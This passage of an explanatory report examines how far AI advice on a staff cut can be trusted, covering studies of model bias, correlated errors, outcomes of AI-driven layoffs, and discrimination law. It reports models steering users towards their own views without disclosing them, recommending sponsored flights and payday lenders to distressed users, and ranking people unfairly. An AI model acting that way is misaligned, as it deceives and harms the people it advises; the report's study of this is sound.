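Own influence measures how far the replies favour the model's side regardless of who is asking, and ask influence measures how far they shift towards the user's side. If a = 3 and b = 1, own influence is 2 and ask influence is 1. The replies favour the model's side with both users, but less strongly with the one who disagrees. If the replies fully supported each user, a would be 4 and b would be −4, so own influence would be 0 and ask influence would be 4.

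When the user requested an argument, all six models supplied it at nearly full strength. Average ask influence was 3.87 and own influence was close to zero, so every model could set its own side aside. They behaved very differently once the user wanted help thinking. These are the results for the hypothetical version of the public-policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
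|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly agreed with the user. Grok often didn't, and answered "No" to cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Claude and Muse have almost identical results in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of these questions and Claude on only 4%. A balanced answer can therefore come from a model that has no strong view or from one that has a strong view but doesn't state it.

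When the decision became the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. The models also pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy. Whether to dismiss 24 people is partly a moral question, though the study included no questions about staff cuts.

One of the technology questions is fairly close to the issue of how a company should organise its staff. The question was whether a small team should adopt pair programming as its regular practice, with two programmers working on the same code together. Claude Sonnet 5 itself was against a blanket rule. Its example replies scored 2.0 for a user who agreed with it and 2.5 for one who didn't, giving an own influence of 2.25 and an ask influence of −0.25. The replies to both users sounded like help testing their own view, and Claude argued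 slightly harder against the user who disagreed with it.

The models rarely disclosed their own view when they criticised the user's. In the hypothetical version, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly (46% when the user leaned away from the model's side and 16% when the user leaned towards it). Of these one-sided replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. Claude disclosed its view in 42% of them, Grok in 1% and Muse in none, so developers could probably get models to disclose more.

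Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three open-weight models. Ministral's advice followed the user's politics almost perfectly, but a simple classifier could still identify the model's own side from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. So a model's internal activity can indicate disagreement with a manager even when the model writes the memo the manager wants.

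High own influence doesn't by itself prove bias. Some of the questions arguably have a correct answer, although the researchers chose them because they thought they had none. When a user asked whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information, Claude opposed it at full strength whichever way the user leaned. That gives the maximum own influence of 4, but it is also good advice. Likewise, if the files show that a cut would lose the firm $1.9 million in its first year, a sound adviser should oppose it to every manager who asks.

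A manager can tell the difference by changing the facts as well. If the cut becomes clearly profitable and the model still argues against it to everyone, a learned leaning is a likely explanation. If the model now recommends the cut, its earlier opposition was based at least partly on the figures. Ask influence is easier to interpret, because a leaning stated in the request without reasons should hardly affect a financial analysis. The manager can score the replies on the same scale, preferably with a colleague who doesn't know which leaning each request stated.

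The study used one English template for each way of asking, its users always stated a leaning, and AI judges did all the scoring. The exact values may therefore not carry over to a long conversation about a real department. But the models differed enough that a company should test its own assistant.

### Comparing the cut with its alternatives

A manager who finds a bias still needs usable advice. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with sponsored flights, they looked for a way to correct the bias. They added one short request at a time to the customer's message and tested each request 100 times on each of twelve models. The table shows the average for the ten open models.

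| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the two OpenAI models, the table request reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 53% to zero. The trials were matched, which allowed McNemar's test to be used on the open models' results. There, the request removed a sponsored recommendation in 465 pairs and introduced one in 6.

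The request with the table also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4%, and nobody tested a table without it. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the customer setting the criterion instead of leaving it to the model.

The results also depended on which AI judge classified the replies. Without an added request, three judges counted sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of the same replies. With the table request, the result barely changed from judge to judge. Before running its own tests, a company should write down what counts as recommending a cut, since a phrase like "consider reducing the team over time" could be classified either way.

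In a separate test of harmful products, the open models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues didn't try the comparison table in this test. They argue that someone in distress is in no position to shop around. A firm that will miss its payroll next month may be in much the same position.

Picking the cheapest option is a bad rule for layoffs, because cutting staff saves the most before the firm counts lost customers. The comparison needs to include what could go wrong, as the next table does for the invented firm, assuming that the software takes over 30% of the work. "Shorter hours" means a four-day week for 20% less pay. "Retraining" means spending $60,000 to move 12 people into sales. "No change" means the firm doesn't adopt the software either.

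| Option | Gain over two years, before any change in revenue | Workload per paid hour after two years (today = 100%) | Extra yearly revenue loss at which the cut loses its lead over this option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 24 posts | $2,280,000 | 117% | – |
| Hiring freeze | about $1,000,000 | about 109% | 2.3% |
| Shorter hours | $1,080,000 | 88% | 2.1% |
| Retraining | −$660,000 | 88% | 5.3% |
| No change | $0 | 100% | 4.1% |

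The last column expresses the worry about service as a number the company can debate. If the finance director thinks the staff cut would lose the firm 3% more of its revenue each year than shorter hours would, shorter hours are the better choice. They also leave some spare capacity if the software works less well than expected. But people may quit over a 20% pay cut, and the table assumes that benefits shrink with pay, which they often don't. Retraining looks like a very bad choice unless the 12 people bring in a good deal of new business, so anyone who recommends it should have to estimate how much.

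The manager should choose the table's rows and columns before asking the AI to fill them in. Otherwise a biased assistant can leave out an alternative such as a hiring freeze. Any probabilities should appear both ways, such as "a 90% chance that revenue holds and a 10% chance that it falls". In the test by Zhang and colleagues, stating both reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary noise. Telling the model to look past the wording left the rate at 22.8%.

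A biased assistant could still enter too low a figure for the revenue the cut would lose, then logically choose the cut. The paired test should therefore compare the figures in the cells as well as the final choice. This would reveal a shift in the estimated loss from 4% to 1%, even if the assistant recommends the cut in both versions.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking several chatbots takes little effort, and it can help when only one of them has a bias. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

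*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Errors were also correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, although these errors were measured against human ratings, which are a less certain standard than an answer key.

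A formula used by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions:

independent votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With φ = 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and three models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel.

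Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Each p is a model's chance of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Suppose two models each approve an unjustified cut 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would approve it in 9% of cases. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Those correlations would raise the 9% to 16.6% and 14.5%. In their data, switching from same-family to cross-family pairs lowered shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method,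 and raised it slightly with another.

Larger groups of models can also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but no vote among those models could have produced the right answer to any of these problems.

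None of these studies asked models for business advice. There, shared biases, such as overestimating pay in AI jobs, could make agreement between models even less informative. Models may also agree on a supplier only because they know the same names. *How Language Models Learn Taste* asked models to name a brand in a product category, and the most common brand made up 76% of the answers.

Contradictions are more useful than agreement because they reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A manager can ask in separate conversations whether the software will handle at least 30% of next year's calls and whether it will handle less than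 30%. If two models each accept both statements, their agreement with each other is not evidence for either one. This check won't catch a model that is consistently wrong.

Disagreement between models gives the manager something to investigate. If one model predicts that the cut will reduce revenue by 1% and another predicts 4%, the manager can ask each for its evidence and check it against the firm's own records. This will probably resolve more than asking a third chatbot would.

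## What happened at companies that cut staff because of AI

A manager can also compare a recommended cut with what happened at companies that have already made one. The more often those cuts paid off, the more trust the advice deserves before anyone checks the analysis behind it.

Nobody seems to have followed similar companies for several years to compare those that cut staff because of AI with those that didn't. Managers therefore have to rely on surveys of executives, older research on layoffs and a few well-known cases. Few of the companies involved have said that an AI recommended the cut, so the evidence is mostly about cuts that executives justified by what AI could do, or would soon be able to do.

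### How many cuts companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives totals of 75,321 cuts for November and 692,510 for the year so far. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 (21%) of those since January to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. In all of 2025, they attributed 54,836 cuts to AI.

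The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI varies too much to measure what AI can do. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a record 38,579 such cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. AI's abilities didn't change that much between those months, so the count probably depends heavily on when a few large employers announce their plans and how they explain them. The count records employers' stated reasons and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut, so it includes any AI washing (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

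The count also leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Lichtenberg notes the same gap in a similar Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 since May 2023. If the invented firm froze hiring in its support department, it could lose 22 of 60 posts in two years without adding to either total.

AI has so far led to fewer staff cuts than executives expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey thought AI would reduce their headcount. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, though 39% now expect one in the coming year. Leaders in customer service, the function in the example of the 60 support staff, are similarly cautious. Of the 321 surveyed by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 31% had made or were planning frontline layoffs because of AI by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human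 agents more responsibilities.

Many companies seem to have cut staff before the AI was in place. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 top executives in 11 countries. According to the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), 60% of organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts tied to AI they were actually using.

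That ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% apparently covers cuts of any size. The survey report, as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, also describes the 60% as "actual or planned" reductions. A later article that Davenport co-wrote describes the same 60% as companies that had laid people off or reduced hiring. So it would be wrong to tell a board that 60% of companies have dismissed people because of AI they don't yet have. The institute also sells advice on getting value from AI, and its research partner, Scaled Agile, sells training. The general pattern is still believable, so a manager could usefully ask whether the software already handles calls at their company or the recommendation assumes that it will.

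### What executives report about the results

The most quoted evidence that these cuts don't pay off is another survey, by Gartner (2026), of 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. They worked at companies that had at least $1 billion in yearly revenue and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported cutting staff. Companies with higher returns on the technology had cut staff about as often as those with modest or negative returns.

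Gartner concluded that layoffs "may create budget room, but they do not create return". Its survey doesn't fully support that conclusion because it compared how often companies cut staff, not how deeply. It can't show whether a company that cut 40% of a department did better or worse than one that cut 5%. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin told Fortune the cuts looked like a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts". Small cuts could hardly have affected returns much.

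The comparison group was small too. If 80% of 350 companies cut staff, only about 70 didn't. If half the companies in each group had high returns, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 13 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm. Executives were also judging the returns on the technology, and a cut can save money even if the technology disappoints.

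Companies that made AI-driven layoffs give a gloomier account. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* (Hoque, Davenport and Scade) cites a survey of 600 HR leaders whose companies had made such layoffs in the year to February 2026. Only 8.4% said the restructuring had achieved what was promised and they would do the same again. About 55% said the layoffs weren't worthwhile because the AI needed more human oversight than expected, and nearly a quarter said nobody had tested the business case first.

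The 8.4% shouldn't be read as a success rate, because it excludes leaders whose companies saved half of what they had hoped for and leaders who were satisfied but would handle the dismissals differently. Hoque and colleagues cite an earlier survey, from April 2025, in which 55% of businesses that had laid people off because of AI admitted to wrong staffing decisions. Some of the other 45% may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. Rehiring is a more concrete sign of trouble. In research by the outplacement firm Careerminds, 35.6% of employers had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut. The article also mentions forecasts by Gartner and the research firm Forrester that about half of certain AI-related cuts will end in rehiring, but these shouldn't count as results.

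Another popular figure is that 90% of executives have seen no productivity gain from AI. It comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper based on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Specifically, 89% reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years.

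This was a representative sample of firms, which makes it better evidence than most of the surveys here, but about 30% of the firms didn't use AI at all. If none of those firms reported an effect, the 11% that did make up about 16% of the firms that use AI. The question also covered three years, and AI models were much weaker for part of that time. Most importantly, the study didn't single out firms that had cut staff. It gives reason to doubt a recommendation that assumes large gains from AI, but it is little evidence of whether layoffs work.

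Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance chiefs about how AI had changed revenue and employment. They calculated from the answers that AI had raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025. The gains were most strongly associated with better products and with reaching or serving customers more effectively. Cutting labour costs had no robust association with the gains, though it mattered somewhat more at large firms. The finance chiefs also believed that AI had improved productivity by more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think this may be because the revenue arrives later.

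Even revenue per worker can mislead someone judging a staff cut. If a company dismisses 5% of its staff and loses 2% of its revenue, its revenue per worker rises by about 3%. But suppose the cut saves pay equal to 1% of the original revenue, and the lost sales had earned a margin of 70 cents on the dollar. The company then loses margin equal to 1.4% of its original revenue, so its profit falls by 0.4% of that revenue. A manager who reads that a company became "more productive" after layoffs should ask what happened to its profit.

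Share prices don't show a clear benefit either. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average market reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. Shares in Block jumped when it announced it was cutting nearly half its workforce, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and the chief executive presented the cut partly as a bet on where AI was heading.

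Ma also found that employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor became sharply more negative after such layoffs, and that firms whose employees were more negative about AI were less productive. Ma concludes that the layoffs undermine the gains from AI. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that employees dislike AI more at companies where it works badly.

### Why struggling firms confuse the comparison

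Companies in trouble cut staff more often than healthy ones, and they usually have worse results afterwards whatever they do. Simply comparing companies that cut staff with those that didn't will make layoffs look harmful even if they help.

In a hypothetical example, 100 firms are struggling and 100 are healthy. Without staff cuts, the struggling firms would earn a 0% return and the healthy ones 10%. Cutting staff raises any firm's return by two percentage points, but 80 of the struggling firms make cuts and only 20 of the healthy ones do.

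| | Struggling firms | Healthy firms | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that cut | 80, earning 2% | 20, earning 12% | 4% |
| Firms that didn't cut | 20, earning 0% | 80, earning 10% | 8% |

The firms that cut earn four points less on average, although every one of them gained from cutting. In general:

observed gap = effect of the cut + (what the cutters would have earned without cutting − what the others earned)

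Here that is 2 + (2 − 8), or −4. The part in brackets is the selection effect, and researchers can't measure it by asking executives whether they cut staff and how their companies are doing.

Comparing a company with its own past has the opposite problem, because it can make layoffs look more effective than they were. Firms often cut staff after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a better one anyway, and the chief executive will probably credit the layoffs for the improvement.

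Researchers try to limit these errors, usually by comparing firms within an industry or by taking earlier performance into account. In *Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations* (1997), Cascio, Young and Morris examined 5,479 changes in employment at large US companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut staff didn't earn significantly higher returns than the average company in their industry, but those that also restructured their assets did. This comparison removes differences between industries, but a company that closes plants and sells divisions may also be better or worse managed than its rivals.

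Later research suggests that the results of staff cuts depend heavily on the circumstances. *Reducing Slack* (Love and Nohria, 2005) found that cuts at large industrial firms were more likely to improve performance when the firm had a lot of spare capacity and acted before it was in trouble. *Dumb and Dumber* (Guthrie and Datta, 2008) found that cuts harmed profitability more in growing and research-intensive industries. A recommended cut is therefore more plausible for an overstaffed department with falling call volume than for a busy one at a fast-growing software company. None of this research covers firms where modern AI took over the work, and cuts at those firms could improve performance more often than earlier cuts did.

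Layoffs can also push out people the company wanted to keep. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, found that downsizing predicted more voluntary departures. At the invented firm, 36 people would do the work of 42 after the cut. If three of them quit and the firm didn't replace them, the other 33 would each have about 27% more work than before the cut.

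### Two reversals and an apparent success

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced a cut much like the one in the example. It planned to eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised, and acknowledged that the jobs had not been redundant. The mistake was in the workload forecast, which a manager can check before dismissing anyone.

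In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept the assistant, although news reports often treat this as a failure of AI. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. The savings figure is Klarna's own, and the company had good reason to impress investors, having gone public two months earlier. Its own workforce had shrunk mainly because it stopped hiring and let people leave, so Klarna is better evidence for a hiring freeze than for a mass layoff. It was also able to correct course by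 adding some people back.

IBM is probably the clearest example of a replacement that seems to have worked. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR employees. Total employment rose because the company put the money it saved into programmers and salespeople. Routine HR questions are easy to define, and a bad answer to an employee doesn't lose IBM a customer. But IBM sells this kind of software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting success, and nobody outside the company has shown how the change affected its profits.

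### What the record adds to one recommendation

A manager can use these results to estimate how likely a staff cut is to pay off before considering the particular company. But the surveys don't give a precise estimate. It would be low if based on the 8.4% who would do the same again and much higher if based on the 45% who admitted no staffing mistake, and neither survey measured profit.

The starting figure matters because it changes how much an AI's recommendation is worth. Of the two invented models described earlier, the one leaning towards cuts recommended 90% of justified cuts and 40% of unjustified ones, and the one leaning against them 60% and 10%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds for any starting figure:

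odds after the recommendation = odds before × (share of justified cuts recommended / share of unjustified cuts recommended)

| Chance that a cut is justified before asking | After the model leaning towards cuts recommends it | After the model leaning against cuts recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 49% | 72% |
| 45% | 65% | 83% |

A pessimistic manager should still be doubtful after the more cautious model recommends the cut, but a more optimistic one could reasonably go ahead.

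Better software is a reason to set the starting figure higher than the older cases suggest. Gartner collected its answers in 2025, the same year as Commonwealth Bank's bot, and models have improved a good deal since. A cut that failed because the software couldn't handle the calls might succeed now. Better software helps less when a company never measured its workload or didn't know which customers wanted to talk to a person.

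The company's own evidence should soon outweigh the averages. Suppose the manager initially puts the chance that the cut will pay off at 30%, then runs the software alongside the full team for two months. If the trial has an 80% chance of passing when the cut would pay off and a 20% chance when it wouldn't, a pass raises the manager's estimate to about 63% and a failure lowers it to about 10%. Waiting two months to cut 24 posts delays $280,000 in pay savings, the same amount the firm would lose in a year if unhappy customers left and took 1% of its revenue with them.

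## Checking who is on the list

Suppose the two-month trial goes well and the firm decides to cut the 24 posts. It still has to choose which 24 people leave, and a manager may ask the AI to rank all 60 and take the bottom 24. That list can be unfair even if 24 is the right number, and none of the checks on the business case would reveal it.

### How a ranking can penalise a group without naming it

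Deleting names, ages and sexes from the staff list is a sensible first step, but the remaining columns can carry much of the same information. The US law firm Carlton Fields (2026) warns that data points nobody has examined closely can become "proxy variables" that disadvantage protected workers.

Ranking staff by total output can penalize people who work part-time. If the AI ranks support staff by calls handled per week, someone who handles 160 calls in 40 hours ranks above someone who handles 100 in 20 hours, even though the part-timer handles five calls an hour and the full-timer four. If most of the part-timers are women, the weekly total pushes women down the list. A yearly total does the same to anyone who took parental or medical leave.

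Written reviews are harder to correct because they can't be divided by hours worked. If managers tend to praise men for leading and women for helping, a model that associates leadership with high performance may rank the men higher for similar work. An employee whose self-review stresses checking AI's work might also be ranked lower, since models marked down résumés that did the same.

In July 2026, after Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs, 26 of its employees sued with a similar complaint about leave. They blame keystroke monitoring, dashboards of AI use and algorithmically assisted performance rankings, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). They allege that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

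All 26 employees had taken protected leave, but that alone is not evidence of bias, because they came together to bring this claim. The useful comparison is between the share of leave-takers Meta dismissed and the share of other employees it dismissed. Meta has those figures.

### What experiments on hiring suggest

Researchers have mostly tested language models on job applicants, and their results disagree about which groups the models disadvantage. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. The 2026 paper *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

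Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews this work, suggests that which gender a model favors may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. The same model can also favor women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended paying the women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. A model that ranks men and women fairly could therefore still suggest unequal severance.

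Some of these biases seem to come from the later training that makes a model useful as an assistant. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten models before and after that training. Afterwards the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted that way. An effect that small would rarely change who is on a list of 24 names, except among people near the cut-off.

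The models also agreed more after the training. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of demographic groups. This may matter more to the people on the list, because if they are dismissed and apply to employers that use similar models, whatever put them on the list may count against them again.

A manager can't tell from any of this which group a particular layoff list will disadvantage. A paired test can show whether the model changes its recommendation when a name or an age changes, but the finished list needs its own check because it can disadvantage a group even if the model ignores both.

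### The four-fifths comparison

The usual first check comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares how often the employer selects people from two groups. For a layoff, being selected means keeping the job:

retention ratio = share kept in the group that fared worse / share kept in the group that fared better

Under the guidelines, a ratio below four fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the AI's list keeps 15 of the 30 women and 21 of the 30 men on the support team. The retention rates are 50% and 70%, so the ratio is 0.71, below the threshold.

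With only 60 people, though, the gap could still be due to chance. If sex had nothing to do with the ranking, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 44 percentage points. In a department of 120 with the same rates, chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time.

Keeping one more woman and one fewer man would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. The manager shouldn't make that swap just to pass, because choosing people by sex is itself discrimination.

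A ratio above 0.8 is not much reassurance either, particularly for a small cut. If the firm dismissed five women and three men, it would keep 83% of the women and 90% of the men, for a ratio of 0.93. But the ratio of women's to men's dismissal rates would still be 5 to 3, as in the larger cut. The manager should therefore compare dismissal rates as well.

The next step is to find out what produces the gap. In this invented breakdown, it comes almost entirely from part-time work:

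| | Women kept | Men kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 12 of 16 (75%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Part-time | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Everyone | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

Women and men who work the same hours rank about equally, but part-timers rank low and most of them are women, so the equal ranking doesn't show that the list is fair. The manager should find out why part-timers rank so low. If the reason is that the ranking uses weekly call totals, the manager should rank everyone again by calls per hour and see who moves.

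Even calls per hour may be the wrong measure. If the software takes over password resets, the 36 people who stay will get the difficult calls, and how fast someone resets passwords is weak evidence of how well they handle difficult calls.

The manager should repeat the comparison for age, race, disability and leave, though some groups will be too small for statistics to help much. If five people took leave last year and four of them are on the list, four or more would end up there by chance about 8% of the time. But someone can read all five files in an afternoon and check whether each score allowed for the months away.

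### The law in December 2026

Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, prohibits treating people differently because of traits such as race or sex. It also prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. Title VII applies to AI tools as it does to any other selection procedure (National Law Review, 2026).

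The federal government has turned against the second part. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) interpretation of disparate impact, including in the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. An employer planning a layoff now should check whether that rule has been issued.

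Private employers would be unwise to stop checking. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability won't disappear with the guidelines, because Congress wrote it into Title VII. Workers can still sue, and the four-fifths comparison is still a useful calculation.

California goes further than federal law. Its Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to automated-decision systems. They require employers to keep the related records for four years, and they make an employer's testing for bias, or the absence of testing, relevant to a claim. From January 1, 2027, rules from the state's privacy agency will require the businesses they cover to notify workers before using an automated system to replace human judgement in decisions such as termination.

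Advance-notice duties depend on the size of the cut, whether or not an AI helped. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. A cut of 24 is below that threshold unless the company makes other cuts at about the same time. In the EU, dismissing 24 of 60 people within a month would usually trigger a duty to consult workers' representatives.

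The US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act gives workers some of the data they need to check a layoff list. If a company offers severance in a group layoff in return for giving up age-discrimination claims, it must tell workers over 40 the job titles and ages of the people it selected and those it didn't. Workers can then calculate the retention rates by age.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems used to decide on contract termination or promotion, or to monitor performance, as high-risk, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley, postponed the main obligations for employment systems until December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). From then, employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before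 using it. The EU's data-protection law already restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes bias testing easier, because a company can compare the groups on its list only if it is allowed to know who belongs to them.

### What the courts have said so far

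The Meta case appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026). On July 17, Judge William Orrick declined to pause the dismissals. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found "serious questions going to the merits", but he held that money could later make up for most of the harm. He was more concerned about four employees on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country.

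The plaintiffs' biggest problem was a lack of evidence. In a Reuters analysis of the case, Wiessner (2026) quotes Orrick as writing that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". They had also signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, which can keep any evidence they uncover from other workers. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick said at an August 24 hearing that the record still didn't persuade him they were likely to win. In arbitration, the plaintiffs can still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

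None of this establishes whether Meta's selection was lawful. In a hiring case that has gone further in court, a federal judge in June refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens job applicants (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies the allegations.

### Which duties amount to an audit

Several of these laws require something that sounds like an audit, but most of the duties can't show whether a list is biased.

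| Duty | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion | Whether one group fares worse |
| Records | California's four years; the EU's six months of logs from December 2027 | How the ranking came about, if somebody looks |
| Notice | The WARN Act; the EU's duty to inform workers from December 2027 | That a layoff is coming, or that the employer uses AI |
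| Human review | The EU's duty to assign competent people from December 2027 | Mistakes about individuals, if the reviewer looks for them |

Testing is the closest thing to an audit, but New York City's law doesn't cover dismissals, and California encourages testing without requiring it. A company that wants to know whether its list is fair will probably have to test it voluntarily, and should do so before sending any dismissal letters.

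### Does human review correct the list?

Meta's defence is that people decided whom to lay off. In a sworn declaration, an HR director said that business leaders made the choices using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure and specialised skills (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The plaintiffs claim that AI-assisted tools had contributed to performance reviews. If they are right, the leaders could have made every decision themselves and still passed on any bias in the ratings.

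The best measurement of what reviewers add comes from recruiting. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 for gender fairness, where higher is fairer. After recruiters reviewed them, the score rose to 0.791, still below the 0.813 that recruiters reached by searching on their own. Recruiters did best when they looked at the recommendations before searching for themselves.

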